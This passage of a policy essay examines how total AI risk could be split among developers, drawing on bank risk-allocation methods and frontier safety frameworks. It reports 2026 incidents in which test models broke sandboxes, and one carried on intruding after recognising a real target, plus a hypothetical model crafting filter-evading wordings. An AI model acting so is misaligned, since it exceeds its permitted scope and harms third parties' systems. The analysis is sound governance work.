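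Forecasting gives a similar picture. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions that had already been settled. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. With *n* forecasters and an average correlation *r*, the average of their forecasts is about as reliable as that of

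*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this is about 1.2, so asking the second and third models adds little.

Part of this correlation arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. Two people who give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss, though neither has made a mistake. The human range also comes from earlier research rather than the same 568 questions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

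Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object more broadly that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst would expect from independent models. When they reanalysed the two leaderboards and allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

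In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, yet the models looked unrelated. With no other models for comparison, the method attributed their shared mistakes to difficult questions. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so the data alone cannot determine how much of the agreement is excessive.

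For a developer multiplying failure rates, though, it hardly matters whether models err together because they are similar or because the questions are difficult. Suppose that a fifth of dangerous requests are hard to recognise, and that each of two filters misses half of those and none of the others. Each filter misses 10 percent overall, so multiplying gives 1 percent for requests that both miss. But the true figure is 5 percent (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), even though the filters' misses are independent among requests of the same difficulty. An attacker who sends only hard requests gets past both filters a quarter of the time.

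Errors on exam questions, job applications and forecasts are very different from catastrophic failures. The models in these studies made ordinary errors often, and nobody was searching for inputs that would make them all fail. Attackers do search for such inputs, which could make dangerous failures more correlated than ordinary ones. But a catastrophe would probably also require people to make mistakes in security or supervision, and studies of models' answers don't show whether those mistakes would coincide.

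### One contractor and three developers

Incidents made public in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence about failures outside the models. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected. The environment belonged to Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, also in an environment Irregular had built.

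*Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Irregular said the Meta case involved the test-environment issue that Anthropic had already disclosed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular also confirmed that the same security issues were behind Google's three incidents. Problems at one contractor therefore contributed to eight known incidents at three competing developers. If each developer had a 1 percent chance of such an incident in a year, and the incidents were independent, the chance of all three having one in the same year would be one in a million.

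The common cause gave the models an opportunity but did not determine how they used it. One Anthropic model recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, while another stopped when it realised its target was real. The second model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when researchers reran the episode from earlier points. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

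Other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown vulnerability, and AISI had deliberately given the models in its tests internet access. Fixing Irregular's environment would not have prevented either incident. The eight cases also cannot be used to estimate β, because companies found and disclosed many of them after OpenAI's report prompted people to look.

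They do suggest how a sum of shares could go wrong. A developer that assumed its contractor's tests were sealed would have understated its risk, and so would every other developer that made the same assumption. Suppose eight developers of equal size each have an error of about 50 percent in their risk estimates. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the total is about 18 percent (50 divided by √8). If the errors all come from the same false assumption, the error in the total is still about 50 percent.

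A regulator could reduce this problem by assessing major contractors directly and giving each its own share. The regulator would have to know which contractors several developers rely on, and for what. In this case, Anthropic and Irregular were working together, and both overlooked the misconfiguration for months.

### When one developer's conduct changes another's risk

With a common cause, each developer's figure can still be correct, as long as the assessor has accounted for the cause. Interactions are a deeper problem. Dividing a target among developers assumes that the risk from developer *i* is a function *r*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) of its own conduct, *x*ᵢ. If developers affect one another, the risk is instead a function *r*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) of every developer's conduct, and no developer can guarantee that it will stay within its share.

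In some cases the risks are substitutes. Suppose that two companies' models give would-be attackers much the same help, and that either model alone would create a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Most attackers need only one of them, so the two together create a risk of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. Adding the two separate figures gives 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high but cautious. The legal test counts only harm that would not have happened without a given model. Under that test each company reports 0.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the sum of 1 × 10⁻⁶ is far too low. Banks have formulas for dividing such a total, but someone first has to assess the two models together to find that total.

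Substitution also weakens the effect of enforcement. If a regulator makes one company block the dangerous requests, most of the attackers will move to the other company's model. The first company's risk falls by much more than the total does, and the second company's risk rises even though that company has changed nothing.

In other cases the risks compound. Suppose company B's filter lets through 1 percent of dangerous requests, which gives B a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Company A then releases a model that refuses to help with weapons but is very good at finding wordings that get past other companies' filters. Assessed alone, A's model also has a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year. With its help, attackers get 10 percent of their dangerous requests past B's filter, and B's risk rises to 1 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, although the separate assessments added up to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

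B has used up its whole share without doing anything. Counting the increase against B would at least encourage B to repair the filter. It would seem fairer to count it against A, but A would then have to assess how its model affects every other AI system in use, including systems it has no right to inspect. Eight developers form 28 pairs and 247 combinations of two or more, and each new release could change many of them.

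One company's haste can also raise the risk from others. If it cuts its testing short to release a model sooner, its rivals may cut theirs to keep up, and some developers' policies explicitly take competitors' conduct into account. The first company's risk figure will not include the pressure it put on its rivals, although a regulator can fairly hold each rival to its own share, since each chose to hurry. Anthropic supports coordinated and verifiable pacing of frontier development, partly to give safety research time to keep up, which one company slowing down alone might not achieve.

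Interactions can also reduce risk. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing its own tests. It found intrusions that the organisations it reached had not noticed. OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped reduce the risk from a competitor's models, but OpenAI would get no credit for this under a scheme of separate shares.

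### CENTRY's budgets for data, hardware and model

One recent proposal does divide AI risk by addition. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a system that watches an AI system's inputs and actions, estimates how much risk comes from its datasets, its hardware and its model, and intervenes when one of the three goes over budget. The central approximation is

*R* ≈ *R*ᴰ + *R*ᴴ + *R*ᴹ

where *R* is the expected harm and the three terms are the parts assigned to data, hardware and model. Each part has a budget, and the budgets add up to the total allowance.

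Expected harm adds up across different events, as the expected number of catastrophes did for the ten sources. But data, hardware and a model are usually joint causes of the same event. If a system can help design a pathogen only because it has dangerous training data, enough computing power and a capable model, removing any one of the three removes the risk, so an assessor could reasonably attribute the whole risk to each.

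The split is therefore partly a matter of convention. Suppose the total risk is 9 units, and data, hardware and the model each have a budget of 3. If the assessor divides the risk equally, each stays within its budget. If the assessor assigns 5 units to data and 2 each to hardware and the model, data exceeds its budget, although the system and its total risk are the same.

Banerjee and Raju acknowledge most of this. They call the split operational, say it does not imply that the components are causally independent, and explain that their calibration procedure absorbs interactions into the three parts. This is sensible when one operator controls the whole system, as a manufacturer does in aviation, because the split is mainly meant to help the operator decide what to restrict. The guarantee that the true risk stays within budget also depends on well-calibrated estimates.

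To cover several AI systems, Banerjee and Raju suggest adding more components and, where appropriate, interaction terms. For two companies, the total would be

*R* = *R*ᴬ + *R*ᴮ + *I*

where *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ are the risks that each company would pose without the other, and *I* is the effect of their interaction. In the example of the substitutes, *I* is −3.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the example of the filter, it is 9 × 10⁻⁶, more than four times the two companies' separate risks combined. The equation balances in both cases, but *I* is in neither company's budget. A regulator could give it a budget of its own, and would then have to decide which company must act when the interaction exceeds it.

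## Dividing risk by marginal contribution, as banks do

A bank needs capital, meaning its owners' money, to absorb losses. The amount depends on the combined risk of all its businesses, and is usually less than they would need as separate firms, because they rarely all do badly at once. Banks still regularly divide the whole amount among their businesses, so that managers can compare each one's profit with the capital it requires. To do this, they have to decide how to divide the saving.

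Suppose a bank has two trading desks. The standard deviation of yearly profit, which measures how far profit typically strays from its average, is $10 million for desk A and $20 million for desk B. The correlation between their profits is 0.5, so they tend to do well or badly together, but not always. In millions of dollars, the standard deviation of the bank's total profit is

√(10² + 20² + 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 20) = √700 ≈ 26.46

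For simplicity, suppose the bank holds capital equal to one standard deviation. The desks would need 30 as separate firms but need only 26.46 together, a saving of 3.54.

### The Euler rule

A risk measure turns a range of possible profits and losses into one number, such as the standard deviation. It is homogeneous if multiplying every position by any positive number multiplies the risk by the same number, so doubling every position doubles the risk.

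A unit's marginal contribution is how much the total changes when someone adds the unit, removes it or slightly enlarges it. The Euler rule uses the slight enlargement. It charges each unit its size times the rate at which the total grows with it. If *u*ᵢ is the size of unit *i* and *R* is the total risk, the charge is

*u*ᵢ × ∂*R*/∂*u*ᵢ

The name comes from Leonhard Euler, whose theorem on homogeneous functions guarantees that these charges add up to exactly *R*. For the standard deviation, the formula becomes

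cov(*X*ᵢ, *X*) / σ(*X*)

where *X*ᵢ is the unit's profit, *X* is the bank's total profit, σ is the standard deviation, and the covariance (cov) measures how strongly the two profits move together. Desk A's covariance with the total is 10² + 0.5 × 10 × 20 = 200, so its charge is 200/26.46, or 7.56. Desk B's is 500/26.46, or 18.90. Enlarging desk A by 1 percent would raise the bank's total by about $76,000, which is 1 percent of its charge.

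Standard deviation treats unusually good years and unusually bad ones alike. Expected shortfall considers only the bad ones. At the 99 percent level, it is the average loss in the worst 1 percent of outcomes. A unit's Euler charge is then its own average loss in those same outcomes:

−E[*X*ᵢ | *X* ≤ −VaR]

Here E is an average, and VaR (value at risk) is the loss that the whole bank exceeds only 1 percent of the time. If the desks' profits follow a bell curve with an average of zero, the expected shortfall is 70.5. Desk A's share is 20.1 and desk B's is 50.4. These proportions are the same as before, but they could be very different if one desk had rare, enormous losses.

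A unit's charge can be negative. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) notes that this can happen under expected shortfall when parts of a portfolio hedge each other, so that one tends to gain when another loses. It can also happen with the standard deviation. If the correlation between the two desks were −0.8, desk A's charge would be −4.47, because the bank would be riskier without it.

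### Removing a unit, or averaging over orders of entry

A simpler approach is to compare the total with and without each unit. Without desk A, the bank would need 20 instead of 26.46, so A's contribution is 6.46. By the same method, B's is 16.46. These add up to 22.92, which leaves 3.54 that neither desk has to cover.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, removes this gap by averaging what each unit adds to total risk over every order in which the units could join. Desk A adds 10 if it joins first and 6.46 if it joins second, for an average of 8.23. Desk B adds 20 if it joins first and 16.46 if it joins second, for an average of 18.23.

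| Method | Desk A | Desk B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each desk as a separate firm | 10.00 | 20.00 | 30.00 |
| Euler rule | 7.56 | 18.90 | 26.46 |
| With and without | 6.46 | 16.46 | 22.92 |
| Shapley value | 8.23 | 18.23 | 26.46 |

With two desks, the Shapley value splits the saving equally, so each gets 1.77. The Euler rule gives 2.44 of the saving to desk A and 1.10 to desk B.

### Why finance singles out the Euler rule

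The main argument for the Euler rule is that it correctly identifies which businesses a bank should expand. Suppose desk A earns $1.6 million a year and desk B earns $3.6 million, so the bank earns $5.2 million on capital of $26.46 million, a return of 19.65 percent. Desk A's return on its share of the capital is 21.2 percent under the Euler rule, which is above the bank's average and suggests expanding the desk, but 19.4 percent under Shapley charges, which is below average and suggests shrinking it. Making desk A 10 percent larger raises the bank's overall return slightly, to 19.69 percent, which supports the Euler rule.

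Tasche (2007) shows in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* that this holds generally. If the risk measure changes smoothly as units grow, the Euler charges are the only ones that correctly indicate whether to expand a unit slightly, whatever profits the units earn. They also add up to the total if the measure is homogeneous.

Tasche also considers sub-additive measures, for which the risk of a combination is never more than the sum of the separate risks. If such a measure is also smooth and homogeneous, no unit's Euler charge is higher than its risk as a separate firm, and with-and-without contributions never add up to more than the total. A bank could scale those contributions up to cover the total, which would give 7.46 and 19.00 in the example, but in general the scaled figures would no longer reliably show which unit to expand.

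Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, starts instead from the properties that a fair allocation should have. He finds that the Aumann-Shapley value has them and is practical to use. This method scales all the units up together from zero to full size and assigns each unit the risk it adds along the way. With a homogeneous risk measure, each unit adds risk at the same rate throughout, so the result matches the Euler rule's.

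Tasche cites one critic of these arguments who finds the Euler rule incompatible with decentralised risk management in large institutions, and two others who conclude that insurers don't need to allocate capital at all.

### Two substitutes that each add nothing

With-and-without contributions are most misleading when sources can replace one another. In the earlier example of two AI companies whose models give attackers similar help, either model alone created a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Suppose now that the models are perfect substitutes, so the risk is still 4 × 10⁻⁶ when both are available. If either company withdraws its model, attackers use the other and the total doesn't change, so each company's with-and-without contribution is zero even though the total risk is 4 × 10⁻⁶.

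The Shapley value assigns each company 2 × 10⁻⁶, because whichever model comes first adds all the risk and the other adds none. If the risk depends only on the more helpful of the two models, it is homogeneous, since doubling the helpfulness of both doubles it. But the Euler rule cannot divide this risk when the models are equally helpful. Improving one model then raises the risk but weakening it does not lower the risk, so there is no single rate of growth to use. If one model is slightly more helpful, the rule assigns all the risk to its developer and none to the other.

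A developer may therefore be right that its marginal risk is small and still be responsible for part of a large total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk depends on the baseline a company compares its model with. The baseline could be a world without AI models, the models available in 2023, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. In the example, the first company's marginal risk is 4 × 10⁻⁶ if the baseline has neither model and zero if it includes the competitor's. The Shapley value is the average of the two.

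The figure of zero shows that no one would be safer if only this company withdrew its model. The company may still use up part of the total risk target, because its competitor can make the same argument. Several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns could let them weaken their standards collectively.

Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of someone who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could say that the worker would have become ill even without its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable anyway. Under the Shapley value, each mine would bear a fifth of the responsibility, because whatever order the mines are added in, the second makes the exposure sufficient, and each mine is equally likely to be second.

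Real models are seldom perfect substitutes. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company weakens its safeguards to match a competitor's. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. The substitution argument is even weaker for accidents. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people exposed to it. If one risky model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second could double that chance.

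Where risks compound, with-and-without contributions are too high instead of too low. In the earlier example of company A's model helping attackers get past company B's filter, each company's separate risk was 1 × 10⁻⁶, but together they created 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Removing either company would lower the total by 1 × 10⁻⁵, so the two contributions add up to nearly twice the total risk. The Shapley value gives each company 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is its separate risk plus half of the interaction. This settles how to divide the interaction between their risk budgets, though company B could reasonably object to having half of it counted against its budget when A released the model.

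The Shapley value also doesn't show how much a company can achieve by acting alone, since attackers can switch to a substitute. With ten perfect substitutes, nine companies could fix their models without lowering the risk. But each company at least has a reason to fix its own model, and the risk disappears if they all do.

### Shapley values for separate banks

The financial crisis of 2008 led researchers to apply this method to whole banking systems. In September 2008, US authorities rescued the insurer AIG because they feared its collapse would damage the wider economy. In 1995, the Bank of England had let Barings fail because it expected no material effect on other banks. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis wanted to quantify such judgements in *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (2009). Supervisors care about the system's stability but can only regulate individual institutions,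 so they need a way to trace the system's risk back to each one.

They defined the system's risk as its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.2 percent of outcomes, and used Shapley values to divide it among 20 large international institutions. For each institution, they needed its size, its probability of default, and its exposure to shocks that affect all of them. They took size from the institutions' liabilities and estimated the other two from market prices at the end of 2007. They assumed that creditors would lose 55 percent of what a failed institution owed.

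None of the three inputs predicted the results well alone. The largest institution had the largest share of the risk, but the institution with the fourth-largest share was one of the smallest and the least exposed to common shocks. It ranked so high because it was comparatively likely to default.

In an artificial system of ten banks that differed only in size, the largest bank was about five times as big as the smallest, but its share of the risk was nearly ten times as large. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016), in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, later proved that, all else equal, a bank's share of the risk grows faster than its size. A regulator who followed this result would set stricter standards for larger banks, whereas equal shares like those in aviation don't depend on size.

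A bank's share of the total risk can also change even if the bank stays the same. In another artificial system, three big banks made up 40 percent of the total size and a group of small banks made up the rest. When Tarashev and colleagues divided the same small-bank business among 25 banks instead of five, the total risk fell slightly because the small banks were more diversified. But the big banks' share of that risk rose from 43 to 68 percent, so their contribution also increased in absolute terms.

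Applying the method requires choices that cannot be settled mathematically, such as which institutions belong to the system, whether to count foreign business, and whether to measure size by assets or liabilities. Market prices tend to understate risk most while it is building up, and supervisors' ratings were not designed to measure how closely banks' risks are linked. Tarashev and colleagues suggest averaging the results of several risk models, weighted by confidence in each, and sorting banks into a few broad groups instead of relying on exact figures.

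Researchers can divide the same total differently. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011) considered loans between banks in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*. When a loan raises the risk of the system, one version of the method attributes the entire increase to the lender, who would bear the loss, while another splits it equally between lender and borrower. Drehmann and Tarashev also found that the earlier method did not correctly handle the risk that banks impose on each other through such loans. Choosing between lender and borrower is similar to choosing between company A and company B in the filter example, and it is partly a judgement about responsibility.

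Another variant suits harm that occurs only above a threshold, as in the earlier example where five $20 billion accidents together made a catastrophe. *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison) studies how much each bank contributes to pushing the system's losses past a critical level. In this version, the order in which banks fail depends on what they own and how much capital they have, so some orders are more likely than others.

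A fair division may also be a poor guide to where a regulator should reduce risk. Bluhm and Krahnen (2014), in *Systemic Risk in an Interconnected Banking System with Endogenous Asset Markets*, found that charging banks in proportion to their contributions does not produce the capital levels a planner would choose for the whole system. The same could be true of AI. If two developers each had a share of 5 × 10⁻⁶ but one could halve its risk much more cheaply, a regulator trying to lower the total would start with that one.

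### What the method would need for AI

An AI regulator would need a joint loss distribution to use any of these methods. This distribution gives the probability of every combination of losses from the developers' systems. A bank can estimate one from past prices, at least for ordinary trading losses. For AI catastrophes, the regulator would face all the problems of measuring a single developer's risk and would also have to estimate how the developers' risks are related.

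The Shapley value requires even more because, as Drehmann and Tarashev point out, the analyst must define the risk of every possible subsystem. There are 2ⁿ subsystems of *n* institutions, including the empty one. Twenty banks form 1,048,576, which a computer can handle once it has a model of the system. Eight AI developers would form only 256, but all but one of these are hypothetical cases in which at least one developer doesn't exist. An assessor would have to judge, for example, how many attacks would happen if only three particular companies offered frontier models.

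Expected shortfall avoids these imaginary worlds, but it depends on very few outcomes. If a regulator simulated 10,000 years of AI development, the worst 0.2 percent would be 20 years. A single year in which one developer's system caused $1 trillion of damage would add $50 billion to that developer's share. Tasche cites research that found estimates of such shares to be very volatile even for financial portfolios. Analysts can reduce the volatility by simulating extreme outcomes more often and then correcting for their extra frequency, but to do this they need to know how extreme outcomes come about.

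A more basic difficulty is that the Euler formula for expected shortfall requires losses that are already assigned to particular units. A bank's accounts show how much each desk lost. If an attack relied on two companies' models, no such record would divide the damage between them, so the regulator would need a rule for dividing it before it could use the formula.

The Euler rule also requires activities that can grow or shrink by small amounts. A bank can make a trading desk 1 percent larger, and an AI developer can run 1 percent more autonomous agents, but publishing a model's weights is all or nothing. The Shapley value can handle such choices if someone can estimate the risk with and without each one.

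Homogeneity is also doubtful for AI. In the filter example, suppose the interaction depends on how widely people use both models. If *u*ᴬ and *u*ᴮ are the levels of use, each set to 1 today, the total in millionths per year could be

*R* = *u*ᴬ + *u*ᴮ + 9*u*ᴬ*u*ᴮ

At today's levels *R* is 11, but doubling both levels raises it to 40 instead of 22. The Euler rule would then assign each company 10, for a total of 20, far more than the actual risk of 11. The Aumann-Shapley value assigns each company 5.5, which does add up to 11. If the companies didn't affect each other, the Euler rule would assign each company its own risk, and there would be no need for the rule. The Euler rule is therefore least reliable for AI in some of the cases where a regulator would most want to use it.

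Even with a suitable formula, someone would need the authority to recalculate the shares and enforce them. In a bank, head office can see every desk's positions and change the desks' limits at any time. Suppose desk B starts to copy desk A's strategy, and the correlation between them rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Desk A's Euler charge then rises from 7.56 to 9.55, which would break a limit of 8 even though desk A's own trading hasn't changed.

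Separate AI companies would be in the same position, but with no head office to recalculate their shares. A developer's share could rise because a competitor adopted the same safety monitor or hired the same testing contractor, and the developer might not know. A regulator doing the recalculation would need confidential information about every company's models, safeguards and customers. It would also need legal authority to tighten one company's limit because of something another company did.

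The shares also measure the risk that exists, whether or not it is acceptable. Because the measure is homogeneous, the bank could reduce its total from 26.46 to 20 by shrinking both desks by about 24 percent, and each desk's charge would fall by the same percentage. An AI regulator could not count on risk falling proportionally in this way. It would have to set provisional limits, wait for companies to respond, and assess them all together again, which is the joint analysis that dividing a target was meant to avoid.

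A single developer could use the method more easily, because its managers can see all the company's products and decide how much risk each may add. Across companies, a regulator could use rough Shapley values to decide which developers need the closest supervision or should pay the highest fees, since an error in a fee is easier to correct than an error in a safety limit. The regulator could also require any developer who claims a small marginal risk to report the risk its model would pose if no competing model were available. For the two perfect substitutes, that risk would be 4 × 10⁻⁶ for each company, and the regulator could see that neither had grounds for reporting zero.

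## Who could set and enforce the shares

No single body has the authority over AI developers that a bank's head office has over its desks, but existing institutions may still hold some of the powers that it involves. To divide a total risk target among developers, someone must be able to:

- set the total
- assign each developer a share
- see whether developers keep to their shares
- stop a developer that exceeds its share
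- bind newcomers, so that a company cannot escape by starting up after the regulator has handed out the shares

The FAA holds most of these powers over airliner design. It sets the standard, sees each manufacturer's safety analysis, and can withhold a certificate from an established company or a newcomer. But it sets no cap across all aircraft types, and it can't decide what other countries certify.

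A manufacturer's duties therefore don't depend on how its competitors behave. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Several AI developers have written a similar argument for lowering safety measures into their policies.

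### Anthropic's case against acting alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic gave up that position in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the total risk depends on many developers. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone.

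The argument is somewhat persuasive, at least where models are close substitutes. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that the collective-action problem is real. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

The argument is less convincing for loss of control, where each developer's systems can add a risk of their own. It also depends on Anthropic's judgement that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which any developer could say about itself. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also think a company that believes only collective action will work should push harder for regulation than Anthropic had by March 2026.

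Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would be based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors), and pacing the frontier as a whole. The first three would help a regulator see what developers are doing and the other two would let it slow them down, but none sets a limit on total risk.

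Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced the same month, shows that a company can take a costly step without waiting for its competitors. The pause restricts Anthropic less than the old policy did, since the company can keep developing models and using them internally. Amodei still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out what the company will do in three situations. In the first two, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

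| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
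| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where even one competitor is careless, which is when an outside authority would be most useful. The second promise is also fragile because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only 41 percent (0.8⁴).

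The policy allows Anthropic to be more careful than this, and the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group of trustees, to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. This is more candid than reporting only the small addition, but it doesn't oblige the company to reduce the risk.

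Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen published safety frameworks had similar clauses, which referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's clause had the most conditions. The company could lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if lowering them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim.

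To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold.
2. The competitor's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold for them. The second step is even harder because competitors keep some safeguards confidential. The third requires an estimate of how all the developers' risks combine. Williams and colleagues add that commercial pressure may bias a company's answers, and that the frameworks don't explain how to carry out the steps.

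Suppose eight developers each pose a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, a total of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. One weakens its safeguards and its risk rises to 1 × 10⁻⁵, which raises the total to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The other seven then weaken theirs, but each keeps its risk 10 percent below the first developer's, at 9 × 10⁻⁶. If the risks add up, the total is now 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, about three times what it was when only one developer had weakened its safeguards. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but a developer that mistook the models for substitutes would believe it had met the condition.

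The same thing can happen slowly, in an industry-wide version of the "boiling frog" problem. Williams and colleagues warn that each company may make a small reduction that looks reasonable on its own while nobody monitors the total.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer contains the clause that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent measures. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others were lax, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do too or if it has a clear lead. It does promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework dropped a sentence that made its adoption of safety protocols depend on other organisations, but still allowed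 lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The new framework's rules for accepting risk make no exception for careless competitors, but OpenAI also still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause.

Both companies also measure some dangers against the technology that existed at a fixed date. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. A competitor's new release cannot shift these baselines, which removes one cause of the boiling-frog problem, but each company still decides for itself how much protection is enough.

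### Europe can withdraw a model but sets no limit

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On paper, then, the EU can monitor developers, stop them within its market, and bind newcomers who want to sell there.

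It does not set a total or assign shares. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company sorts its models into tiers by how dangerous their abilities are. It makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed into a new tier, and deploys the model only if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The framework sets no maximum probability of harm, so the Commission could check whether OpenAI had followed a sound process but not whether it had kept within a share.

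Companies define catastrophe differently. OpenAI's framework counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. If each company reported a single risk figure under its own definition, a regulator could not add the figures together.

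European law also leaves some room for arguments about competitors. Williams and colleagues read the EU's Code of Practice as allowing a developer to consider open models when it decides how secure its own models must be. They find it less clear whether a developer may also consider them when it decides on safety measures.

### The United States has stopped models without publishing a rule

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The agencies must then design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The government can have access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right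 Map for AI Oversight*, considers this a basis for a workable system but objects that the order doesn't make the system mandatory.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It invoked export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the overall arrangement a de facto licensing system.

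These events show that the US government can, within days, stop a leading American developer from releasing a model. It is much less clear whether the government could use this power to enforce a share, because a developer would have to know its limit beforehand. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, so a newcomer might not know whether it was subject to the system.

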